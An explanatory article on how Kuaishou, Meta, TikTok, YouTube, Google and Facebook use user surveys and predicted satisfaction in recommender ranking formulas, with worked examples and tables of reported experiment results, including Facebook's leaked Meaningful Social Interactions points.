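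Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain" instead of a numerical scale. The "Uncertain" option is there so that undecided viewers don't have to guess. Viewers answer with one tap at the bottom of the screen while the video keeps playing.

### Meta's interest survey model

Meta calls its model for Reels the User True Interest Survey model, or UTIS. Thousands of survey answers a day are very few for training a neural network that has to cover all of Reels. Christakopoulou and colleagues warn that with data this sparse, a model with many parameters can memorise its examples. Meta therefore kept its main ranking model unchanged and trained a lightweight extra layer on top. This layer takes the main model's predictions of what a user will do with a video, along with additional features describing the user's behaviour, the content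 and the user's interests, and outputs the probability that the user is satisfied with the match.

The simplest layer of this kind adds up the main model's predictions, using weights learned from the survey. With invented weights, the total might be −1.5, plus 4 times the chance of a like, plus 2 times the chance of watching to the end, which the layer then turns into a probability. A video with a 20% chance of a like and a 60% chance of completion gets a total of 0.5, or a 62% predicted chance of a yes. Another with a 2% chance of a like and an 80% chance of completion gets 0.18, or 54%. The second video scores lower, even though viewers are more likely to finish it, because likes predicted satisfaction better in the survey and so have a larger weight.

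Before training, Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response. It then compares the survey answers with the model's predictions and with the older rules of thumb it had used to infer interests.

| Measure | What it means | Older rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos marked as a true interest, the share viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos viewers said were a true interest, the share marked as one | 45.4% | 66.1% |
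| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Meta doesn't state what proportion of survey answers were "yes", but we can calculate it from these three figures, and it comes out at about 39% for both the rules and the model. Per 1,000 answers, about 393 were "yes". Of those 1,000, the old rules marked 369 videos as true interests, got 178 of them right and missed 215 others. UTIS marked 411, got 260 right and missed 133.

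A rule that marked every video as "not an interest" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules Meta was using. Meta's old rules were thus a very weak baseline. UTIS is about ten percentage points more accurate than that simple rule, which is a real gain but smaller than the comparison with the old rules implies.

Precision rose from 48.3% under the old rules to 63.2% with the new model. Social Media Today reported that Meta's recommendations had achieved "only" a 48.3% alignment with users' true interests and that this had risen to more than 70%, but that compares the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy. All of these figures describe how well a classifier sorts videos, not the share of the Reels feed that people liked.

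Meta also ran live tests on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and content that broke Meta's rules fell by 0.34%. These percentages are presumably relative changes, so if 40 answers in 100 had been high before, about 42 would be high afterwards. Meta says that likes, shares, follows and retention also rose, and that people saw more niche videos. It doesn't say how long the tests ran or give any margin of error. The ratings came from surveys like those used to train the model, so they can't show whether users would also favor the new feed if asked a different question.

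Meta uses the predictions in the final formula and also to help choose which videos become candidates. It uses them to reorder its profile of each user's interests, then fetches more videos that match. It also trains some of its retrieval models to imitate UTIS's predictions. Because UTIS learned partly from the main model, the main model's mistakes can spread to these retrieval models, which help choose the videos it ranks.

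Meta says its remaining problems include bias in how it samples and delivers surveys, and handling users with little engagement history. The second problem is hard to avoid because the model uses engagement predictions as inputs.

### TikTok's two models

At TikTok, Yu and colleagues (2024) built the survey model from scratch. Its inputs are general descriptions of the user, the video and the creator, and it has a separate output for each answer of interest, such as "I don't like it" or a particular reason for calling a video inappropriate. They blanked out each feature in turn to see how much the predictions worsened, and found that language, region and device mattered most. The predictions therefore depend more on the kind of viewer someone is than on what is distinctive about that person.

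A second model predicts whether the user will submit an answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. Like Google, TikTok weights each answer by one over this predicted chance. The engineers report two measures of the effect. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen video that got the predicted answer higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is how far the average prediction is above or below the actual rate.

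| Survey | AUC, before and after weighting | Calibration error, all who answered | Calibration error, quarter least likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the video | 0.742, 0.766 | +6%, −5% | −7%, −2% |
| Sexual content | 0.753, 0.781 | +15%, +2% | −74%, −46% |
| Inappropriate | 0.785, 0.796 | +8%, −3% | +57%, −30% |

Weighting helped in every row, but the model still underestimated complaints about sexual content by nearly half among the people least likely to answer, the group the correction is meant to help. The percentages for this group are uncertain because it supplies few answers.

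Most of the AUC gain from weighting disappears when the underlying model is better. When the engineers added modules that made fuller use of features such as language and region, the AUC for dislikes rose to 0.772 without weighting, and weighting then added only 0.0002. For the other two surveys, it added 0.001 and 0.002.

In live tests in 2024, weighting cut the rate at which surveyed users reported sexual content by 1.44% and inappropriate content by 3.53%. When TikTok recalculated the first result, weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of submission to account for people who didn't respond, the drop was 3.9%, more than double the original figure. After the full system launched, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The improved modules alone raised long-term retention by only 0.01%.

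Ranking a feed mainly requires predicting which of several videos a particular person would prefer. Hardly anybody answers surveys about several videos, so TikTok couldn't test this with survey answers and used button taps instead. For the satisfaction survey, it checked whether the model ranked videos that a user had liked, shared or saved above those the user had not. The results need to be interpreted with care, because the survey was meant to capture something that likes don't, but the model was judged by how well it agreed with likes.

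### Kuaishou's training method

Kuaishou's engineers worried that a small number of questionnaire answers would have no effect on a model that also learns from a vast number of clicks and views, so they gave the answers their own small set of parameters inside the main model and their own output. They train these parameters only on the questionnaire answers, and the main model's other parameters only on the clicks and viewing data.

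A third step transfers what the questionnaire branch has learned to the main model. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that language model developers use to train on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Here, training pushes the main model to score a video with a better questionnaire answer above one with a worse answer. The push is strongest where the main model separates the two less clearly than the questionnaire branch does. The branch keeps learning from new answers, so the comparison stays current. When the app ranks videos, it uses only the main model's output. Meta and TikTok both add a predicted answer to their formulas, whereas Kuaishou uses the answers to change its existing predictions.

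The engineers tested the method for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app. The "satisfied" measure rose by 0.93% in the first part and 0.53% in the second, and the "dissatisfied" measure fell by 0.65% and 1.13% respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent, forwarding by just over 2%, and a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. A week is too short to find out whether these changes lasted.

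Kuaishou's method doesn't weight the answers for non-response, even though the response rate is under 2%. The questionnaire feedback rate also seems to have risen by about 1.6% to 1.7%, so the mix of people answering may have changed during the test. That could have made the measured gain in satisfaction larger or smaller than the real one.

### How good the predictions are

Cunningham and colleagues report that one of the seven platforms at their workshop said its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers, although better is possible in some cases. Correlation runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), and squaring it gives the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, which here is 4%. If predictions and answers both roughly follow a bell curve, the model correctly picks which of two videos a user would rate higher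 about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Meta's published figures imply better predictions. They convert to a correlation of about 0.4 between UTIS's yes-or-no predictions and viewers' answers, compared with about 0.14 for the old rules. TikTok's AUC of 0.77 is harder to compare because the equivalent correlation depends on how common the predicted answer is. If only one viewer in twenty dislikes a typical video, that correlation is roughly 0.2. The three companies ask different questions of different people, so these figures can't reliably rank them.

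Predictions are weak partly because some people answer surveys at random, which TikTok's engineers list as an unsolved problem. If a third of people do this, a model that would otherwise achieve a correlation of 0.3 can reach only 0.2.

A weak predictor can still improve a feed, because the platform picks a few videos out of hundreds every time somebody opens the app and doesn't need to be right about each one. Even if predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with survey answers, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would average about a third of a standard deviation above the mean in those answers. But the weak correlation is also a reason not to let predicted satisfaction override everything else, and not to treat the model's score for one video as that user's opinion of it.

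Errors that all point the same way are worse, because they don't average out over many videos. A layer built on engagement predictions can make this kind of error. Suppose the main model predicts the same chances of a like, a share and a full watch for a recipe video and a clip of strangers fighting, but the user would value the first and regret the second. A layer that uses only those predictions must give both the same score. Additional features can separate them, which is presumably one reason Meta added some. The layer can also absorb a bias unrelated to the video. For example, Chen and colleagues measured a tendency on Instagram for predicted likes to reflect how freely a person likes things in general.

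The companies' results don't show whether this problem is mild or serious. Kuaishou found that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying, and it presents this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid. But the same correlation suggests that a model could predict survey answers fairly well just by predicting engagement. Meta's ratings and engagement both rose, which could be a result of that shortcut or of people engaging more because they are seeing videos they care about. A more informative test would use only held-back answers about videos with high predicted engagement, and check whether the model can tell which of them viewers rated badly. Meta's post and the TikTok tables don't include that breakdown.

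Several platforms at the workshop had also noticed that the same survey model worked better for some users than others, and better on some content than others, such as cats compared with politics. They suggested collecting more answers where the model does badly. That means showing more surveys to people who watch political videos or who seldom respond, though the people who seldom respond will mostly ignore the extra surveys too.

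## Adding predicted satisfaction to the ranking formula

A predicted survey answer has no effect on a feed until the platform combines it with its other predictions. Suppose a platform is ranking two videos. It predicts that the user will watch video X for 6 minutes and has a 0.3 chance of giving it a high rating, meaning four or five stars. For video Y, it predicts 4 minutes and a 0.8 chance. Which video comes first depends on how the platform combines predicted watch time with the chance of a high rating.

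| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes alone | 6 | 4 | X |
| Minutes × chance | 1.8 | 3.2 | Y |
| Minutes + 2 × chance | 6.6 | 5.6 | X |
| Minutes + 4 × chance | 7.2 | 7.2 | Tie |
| Minutes + 6 × chance | 7.8 | 8.8 | Y |

Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a high rating gives an estimate of valued watch time. In a weighted sum, the weight is the number of minutes of viewing that a guaranteed high rating is worth. Y has 2 fewer minutes but a 0.5 higher chance of a high rating, so it ranks higher only if the weight exceeds 4.

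Adding and multiplying behave differently when videos vary in length. If both videos were ten times longer, at 60 and 40 minutes, the product would still favour Y, by 32 to 18, but the sum would favour Y only if the weight on satisfaction exceeded 40. A weight tuned on short clips would barely affect the ranking of long videos. A product can also be weighted, using exponents. If the score is the minutes times the chance raised to the power *b*, then *b* = 0 ignores satisfaction, *b* = 1 gives the plain product, and Y overtakes X at about *b* = 0.41.

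The plain product is accurate only if viewing time and rating are unrelated, and they usually aren't. Suppose the people who would rate X highly watch it for 10 minutes and everyone else watches for about 4.3. The average is still 6 minutes, but the expected valued watch time is 3.0 minutes, not the 1.8 that the plain product gives. Y still ranks higher here, but if the scores were closer, the plain product could rank a video that a minority loves too low.

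YouTube does not publish its ranking formula. In 2021 it argued that listing a formula would not explain much, because its system learns every day from more than 80 billion pieces of information. But in 2019 its engineers had revealed something about the formula's structure.

### YouTube's multitask ranker

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that ranked the videos YouTube suggested to someone already watching one. Several retrieval methods collected a few hundred candidates, for instance by matching the current video's topic or finding videos that people often watched alongside it. A neural network then made several predictions about each candidate. The engineers grouped these into engagement objectives, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction objectives, which included button presses such as likes and dismissals as well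 as ratings.

Networks that make several predictions usually share their lower layers, which saves computing power. But when the predictions have little to do with each other, sharing can make all of them worse. What makes somebody click on a thumbnail may say little about how they will rate the video. YouTube's engineers replaced part of the shared layers with several small networks called experts, and gave each prediction its own "gate", which decides how much to rely on each expert:

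$$f^k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g^k_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the network's internal description of the user, the video and the context, $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g^k_i(x)$ is the share that prediction $k$ gives to that expert. The shares add up to 1. After training, the satisfaction predictions relied heavily on a few experts, while some engagement predictions shared several. In about one training run in five, the gates stopped using most of the experts. The engineers fixed this by switching off experts with a 10% probability during training.

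The system also had to correct for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top of a list. A small side network estimated how much position contributed to each click, and the system left out that contribution when it ranked new videos. This raised engagement by 0.24% in a live test. Without the correction, the engagement half of the formula would partly reward videos for having ranked well before.

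The system then combined the predictions into one score by what the paper calls "weighted multiplication". Engineers tuned the weights by hand for both engagement and satisfaction. The paper gives neither the weights nor the exact function, but presumably each prediction has an exponent, like *b* above. Since this step comes after the predictions, the engineers could change the balance between engagement and satisfaction without retraining the network.

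Live tests on YouTube compared the new design with the ordinary shared one. They measured engagement as time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction as ratings in user surveys. Network size is the number of multiplications a network performs.

| Network | Size | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
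| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

This table compares network designs, and the baseline was already a multitask ranker, so the results don't show the effect of adding satisfaction to YouTube's ranking. Better predictions can raise watch time and ratings together because they help the system find videos that do well on both. But once the predictions are as good as they will get, changing the weights to raise one objective will generally lower the other. The paper reports no test of changing the weights. It also doesn't give margins of error or say how long the live tests ran.

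### A recommender with satisfaction in its reward

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, put satisfaction into training instead of a final formula. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In their Google recommender, an action is recommending an item and the reward is a number that depends on what the user does next. Later rewards count too, at a discount:

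$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The training data came from the recommenders that were already running, so the method adjusts for how much more or less often the new system would make each recommendation than they did.

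To see how much an engagement-only reward would miss, the researchers examined more than two million interactions that had survey answers. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but ratings varied widely among items finished to the same extent.

The network has one part that chooses items and another that predicts whether the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. Both use the same description of the user and the item. Because survey answers are scarce, the researchers stopped the satisfaction part from altering that shared description. They also started training with a reward based only on engagement and added predicted satisfaction once the predictions were good enough.

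The new reward is the engagement reward multiplied by a satisfaction factor:

$$\tilde R=R^e\times h(\hat s)$$

where $R^e$ is the engagement reward, $\hat s$ is the predicted chance of a high rating and $h$ is a function that the designers choose. They tried two versions. One used the predicted chance as it was, like the plain product in the table of videos X and Y. The other, which they call a hinge, used the chance only if it was above 0.75 and otherwise set the whole reward to zero.

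A third invented video, Z, shows the difference more clearly. It has 10 expected minutes and a 0.7 chance of a high rating. Under the plain product it scores 7.0, well ahead of Y's 3.2. Under the hinge Z scores zero and Y still scores 3.2. The hinge is a blunt rule, because Z would score 7.6 if its chance of a high rating were 0.76, while videos with chances of 0.74 and 0.05 both score zero.

The hinge nevertheless worked better than plain multiplication, which reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not raise satisfied engagement by a statistically significant amount. Christakopoulou and colleagues concluded that the system needed to distinguish more sharply between highly satisfying items and merely acceptable ones. That makes sense because most of the platform's interactions already scored above 0.5 for predicted satisfaction, so multiplying by the score shrinks most rewards by a similar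 amount and leaves their order much the same.

The live experiment ran for more than a month on a fixed, randomly assigned share of traffic. The comparison group used the same recommender with a reward based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
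| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

A separate model, with different inputs and a different design, supplied the predicted ratings behind the two engagement rows. This makes the results less likely to reflect only quirks in the recommender's own satisfaction predictions. However, both models predict survey answers, so they share any flaws in the surveys. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because the satisfaction model was not trained on them.

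The paper doesn't report total engagement or retention. If all engagement is either satisfied or unsatisfying, we calculate that the total rose only if the satisfied part made up more than about 80% of it. Below that share, the platform gave up some engagement for better ratings.

The effects were probably small partly because the researchers changed only one of several systems that propose candidates. A ranking model still chose the final list. A reward at the candidate stage can bring in satisfying videos the feed would otherwise miss, but it cannot make the ranking model put them first.

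The peer-reviewed version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports the same live results, so the evidence is at least five years old despite its 2025 date. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, by engineers at Kuaishou, criticizes reward functions that designers fix in advance because they cannot adapt as new answers come in. The 0.75 threshold is open to that criticism, though the Google recommender itself kept learning from new interactions within a day.

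### Why the weights are hard to choose

Zhao and colleagues tuned their weights by hand to perform best on engagement and satisfaction, but there is often no single best setting. Suppose one setting raises watch time by 0.5% and leaves ratings unchanged, while another raises ratings by 2% and cuts watch time by 0.3%. An experiment can't determine which is better until someone decides how much watch time to give up for higher ratings. That decision depends on the company's goals, even if engineers set the weights.

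A firm that chooses retention as its goal and looks for the weights that bring the most people back may still have to make the judgment, because some effects take much longer to appear than a launch test lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a ranking formula without some of its quality terms, such as the one that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than everybody else. A team relying on a one-month test would have removed the terms. These terms measured quality, not predicted satisfaction, but a satisfaction term could easily look bad at first for the same reason.

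Retention is also very noisy compared with the changes that firms hope to find. Suppose 60% of a platform's users come back the next day, and a new weight raises that figure by 0.04%, about the size of Kuaishou's gain in seven-day retention, to 60.024%. By the simplest calculation, a test would need about 65 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Firms can reduce that number by adjusting for each user's past behaviour, and the largest platforms have enough users for such a test. But ten weights with only three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, too many to test each one this way.

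Cunningham and colleagues write that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments that depend on context. Facebook and two of the platforms at their workshop reported ranking political or health content differently from other content. On such a platform, satisfaction may not have a single weight.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using models that predict survey answers. Several said that at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention but others did not, depending on how the question was worded and whether the firm counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether these predictions correlate with retention. Even a solid correlation would not show how much weight to give predicted satisfaction in the ranking formula, because people who rate videos highly may simply like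 the platform more.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) offers a way to think about the problem that starts from what the user values and not from retention. Its model has one user and two producers, each with one item. The platform's prediction that the user will engage with item *i* through behaviour *j* (a click, a like and so on) has four parts:

$$y_j(i)=v(i)+b_j(i)+\xi_j(i)+e_j(i)$$

- $v(i)$ is the item's true value, meaning how the user would judge it on reflection.
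- $b_j(i)$ is the bias, or the user's tendency to engage with the item in that way whatever its value.
- $\xi_j(i)$ is random error from having limited data.
- $e_j(i)$ is the producer's effort to manipulate people into that behaviour.

Good weights have to balance all of these, and treating a survey answer as another behaviour shows why a platform might sensibly give it a low weight. Suppose one video is worth 1 unit more to the user than another. Predicted watch time is precise but biased towards the worse video, so on average it favours the better one by only 0.2, with a random error of 0.5. The predicted survey answer has no bias and favours the better video by the full 1 unit, but with so few answers its random error is 2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then

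- ranking by watch time alone puts the better video first 66% of the time;
- ranking by the survey prediction alone does so 69% of the time;
- the best combination does so 74% of the time, and gives the survey prediction about a third of the weight of watch time.

So the more faithful signal gets the smaller weight. If the platform collected enough answers to halve the survey's random error, the best weight would become four times as large, and the better video would come first 86% of the time. An outsider therefore can't tell from a low weight alone whether a company cares little about satisfaction or predicts it poorly.

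The last term, manipulation, is the hardest to test. Creators ask viewers to like and subscribe because they believe it helps their ranking, and a higher weight gives them more reason to try. An experiment on a small share of viewers gives creators almost no reason to change their videos, so it will miss their response. The long-running comparisons with chronological feeds miss it too because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, they measured effects only on viewers. Random surveys are probably harder to manipulate than buttons, since nobody can choose to receive one, though creators could still ask viewers for five stars.

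### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Recent descriptions of these systems list the signals used but mostly omit their weights. Meta's "modest boost" for Reels with a high predicted survey score, from January 2026, is about as close as a large platform has come to stating how much satisfaction counts, but Meta gave no number. Search Engine Journal quotes Beaupré of YouTube listing likes, dislikes and survey responses among the company's measures of satisfaction, without indicating their relative importance.

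Research papers disclose a little more, within limits. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) describes a fixed reward based on views, completions, likes, shares, skips and dislikes, none of which is a survey answer. It adds that, because of confidentiality, "the full industrial reward schema cannot be disclosed".

Some 2026 systems use "satisfaction" to mean something other than what users report. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker that aims for long-term member satisfaction by training with more weight on engagements that tend to precede good long-term outcomes, such as members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a satisfaction reward for search on a short-video app, which combines a retention signal with a check on whether the user rewrote the query right after seeing the results. A rewritten query sets the reward to zero, a veto like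 Google's hinge. These measures may well track satisfaction, but a user who keeps returning to a service they regret using would also score well on them.

Even a published weight would be hard to interpret without the predictions it multiplies. The weighted sum from the start of this section, with a weight of 4 on the chance of a high rating, is an example. If the predicted chances for a user's candidate videos range from 0.7 to 0.9, satisfaction can shift one video's score relative to another's by at most 0.8 minutes. If expected viewing times range from 1 to 20 minutes, satisfaction will hardly ever decide which video comes first. The same weight would matter far more on an app full of 15-second clips. It would be more useful for the platform to disclose how often the top video changes when it removes the satisfaction term.

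## Facebook's meaningful social interactions points system

Platforms rarely publish the weights in their ranking formulas, but some of Facebook's became public after Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, leaked internal documents in 2021. She gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and news organisations obtained copies. The documents include notes on Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), the points system that Facebook introduced to its News Feed in January 2018. Journalists have used these notes to report how many points each kind of interaction earned, how staff chose the numbers and how the change did in Facebook's own tests. Most of the figures date from 2017 to 2020, and Facebook has revised the system many times since.

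### Why Facebook changed the feed

Facebook publicly justified the change with research on well-being, which Ginsberg and Burke (2017), both Facebook employees, had summarized a few weeks earlier in *Hard Questions*. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, some University of Michigan students spent ten minutes only reading Facebook, while others posted or chatted with friends on it. By the end of that day, the readers' mood was lower than that of the other group. In a study by Facebook and a Carnegie Mellon researcher, people who sent or received more comments, Timeline posts and messages said they had become less lonely, less depressed and better supported. The improvements were greater when people talked with close friends, and posting status updates alone did not produce them. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study in which people who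 liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though the causes aren't clear.

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show them higher up, and it would favour posts from friends and family over public content. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. He warned that Pages, the public profiles of publishers and businesses, might lose reach and traffic. He also said that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

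The news article in Mosseri's list doesn't fit the research very well. The Carnegie Mellon study was about one-to-one contact, which was beneficial mostly between close friends, and the people who argue under a news article are often strangers.

Facebook also had a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, according to internal memos reported by Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021). Original posts, such as a paragraph and photo about the death of a dog, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop it. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that they never really worked out the cause, though they thought video and other professional content was probably part of it. In a training video, an employee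 said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

There is nothing wrong with having both motives. If contact with friends makes people happier, and happier people come back, one change serves both. The motives conflict only when a change would make interactions healthier but fewer, and Facebook faced that choice in 2020 over reshares.

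### How Facebook set the points

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, describes how staff chose the point values. Facebook adopted meaningful interactions as News Feed's goal in November 2017 and had a first version ready by the end of December. In that time it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the form of the interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

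Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many extra original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflect both what people called meaningful and what got them to post more.

| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
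| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz put the RSVP at 30 points, so they may have seen a different version. The table also shows that a bare reshare counted as much as five likes, even though surveyed users did not much value having their posts reshared.

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. The length requirement would exclude "Congratulations to you both" but not "you should be ashamed of yourself."

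Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the two people. Between members of the same group it multiplied them by 0.5, and between strangers by 0.3. The score of a post is

$$\text{MSI}=\sum_{k} w_k\,m_k$$

where $k$ numbers the interactions on the post, $w_k$ is the points for that type of interaction and $m_k$ is the multiplier for how close the two people are.

A user survey informed the weights, but the score itself counted only behaviour. A comment earned 30 points whether or not the exchange meant anything to the person who wrote it or the person who received it. A "worth your time" survey at least collects an opinion of the post from someone who has seen it. Burrell, the research director of the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey behind the weights looked limited, since the notes don't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.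 A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a lot of internal and external research had gone into MSI, that the company had run three tests of it at different strengths before launch, and that it wasn't a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares already counted in ranking.

### What the points reward

Suppose a holiday photo gets 200 likes and nothing else, while a post about a local road scheme gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 8 significant comments. These are their scores without the multipliers.

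| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Significant comments | Score | Score with angry worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 200 × 1 | none | none | 200 | 200 |
| Road scheme | 20 × 1 | 10 × 5 | 8 × 30 | 310 | 260 |

The road scheme post outscores the photo with 38 interactions to the photo's 200. Making the angry reaction worth zero points doesn't change the order, because comments supply 240 of the road scheme post's 310 points. For the photo to score higher, Facebook would also have to cut the value of a significant comment to less than 22.5 points.

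The multipliers help in some cases. Metz gives none for close friends, so this example assumes 1. If friends liked the photo and strangers fought over the road scheme, the photo wins by 200 to 93. If the argument is among members of the same group, the road scheme scores 155 and still loses. But if it is among friends, the road scheme scores the full 310 and beats the photo. The multipliers account for who is talking but not for how they talk to each other. They also do little when somebody reshares a provocative article to their own friends, because the people arguing under it presumably know each other.

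Facebook used the points to judge whether the change was working, and ranked the feed to maximize them. If the ranking formula gives predicted interactions the same weights as the metric, a 1% chance of a significant comment is worth 0.3 points, the same as a 30% chance of a like. A post would then score very well if one in fifty people felt compelled to answer it, even if most people scrolled past.

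Facebook's ranking formula already weighted reactions five times as heavily as likes before MSI. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that Facebook adopted this ratio in 2017, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing the same reporting, describes a staff member asking, as devil's advocate, whether the extra weight would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed.

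### What Facebook's tests found

Facebook measured the effects of MSI in several ways, and the answers look inconsistent at first.

| Measurement | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, August 2018 | Time on the platform fell, the fall in comments slowed, daily users mostly rose | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Holdout, 2018 | 0.5% more people at the highest level of satisfaction | Cunningham and colleagues |
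| Survey of 100,000 people, compared with a six-month holdout, 2018 | No difference in general well-being | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Repeated surveys, summer 2018 | Many users felt their feeds had got worse | Hagey and Horwitz |

The August tests are good evidence that MSI helped the business, but they can't show whether people were better off, because daily users include people who return to continue an argument. The effect on time is less certain. According to an internal research note from November 2019 that Metz cites, MSI raised interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed throughout 2018. The note and the August results could both be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or if the August tests caught a dip, but the two accounts don't establish whether either explanation is correct.

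In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September the company was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, and that improving the ranking of public content would do more. At least by this measure, the retention benefit seems to have run out within about a year.

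The 0.5% gain in satisfaction comes from comparing users who had the change with a holdout who did not, so the change probably caused it. The gain is very small, equivalent to going from 20 people in 100 at the top level to 20.1. Other internal results, from 2019, covered satisfaction with the feed, relevance, and whether the feed showed people who were important to the user. These were not statistically significant, or only barely so. The last result is disappointing because the change was supposed to bring people closer to their friends.

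The well-being survey tested Facebook's public claim most directly. We calculate that with 100,000 people split evenly between the two groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.04 points on a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a typical standard deviation of 2 points. If the holdout was only a twentieth of the sample, the detectable difference would be about twice as large. Either way, MSI cannot have made the average user much happier than the average person in the holdout over those six months.

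A holdout can still miss benefits that reach people through their friends. If MSI makes your friends comment more, you get more comments even if Facebook kept your own feed on the old system, and the Carnegie Mellon study linked receiving comments to feeling better. This would make the measured difference between the two groups too small. Cunningham and colleagues also warn against treating such null results as proof that platforms don't affect well-being. Even large ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and an average can hide a bigger effect on a few people.

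The summer surveys seem to have tracked opinion over time, with no holdout for comparison. They show a widespread view among users that their feeds were getting worse, rather than a small difference between groups, but they can't show that MSI was responsible. Facebook was also in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a consultancy's use of data from millions of profiles, and people angry with a company may well think less of its product.

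The survey and holdout results can both be correct. Suppose the share of people at the top level of satisfaction falls over the summer from 20% to 18% in the holdout and to 18.09% among everyone else. MSI would then have produced its 0.5% relative gain, even though satisfaction fell in both groups.

### Points from further down the chain

Part of the ranking formula concerned people other than the user looking at the feed. Facebook called it "downstream MSI". A post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook has not published the formula, but a simple version would be

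$$s(u,i)=v(u,i)+r(u,i)\,D(u,i)$$

Here $v$ is the number of points Facebook expects from user $u$'s own interactions with post $i$, $r$ is the probability that the user reshares it, and $D$ is the number of points expected from people further down the reshare chain if the user reshares it.

In an invented example, a recipe has an expected 0.6 points from the user's own interactions and a 1% chance of being reshared, which would add 10 points from other people's interactions. It scores 0.7. A rumour about a politician has only 0.4 expected points from the user, but a 2% chance of a reshare that would add 40 points, so it scores 1.2. Without the downstream term, the recipe would rank first. The rumour ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to interact with it, because of the interactions it is expected to prompt among other people.

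Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Cunningham and colleagues report that several participants in their workshop, who were staff from other platforms, had also found negative relationships between sharing and quality, especially for posts with long reshare chains or high predicted downstream engagement.

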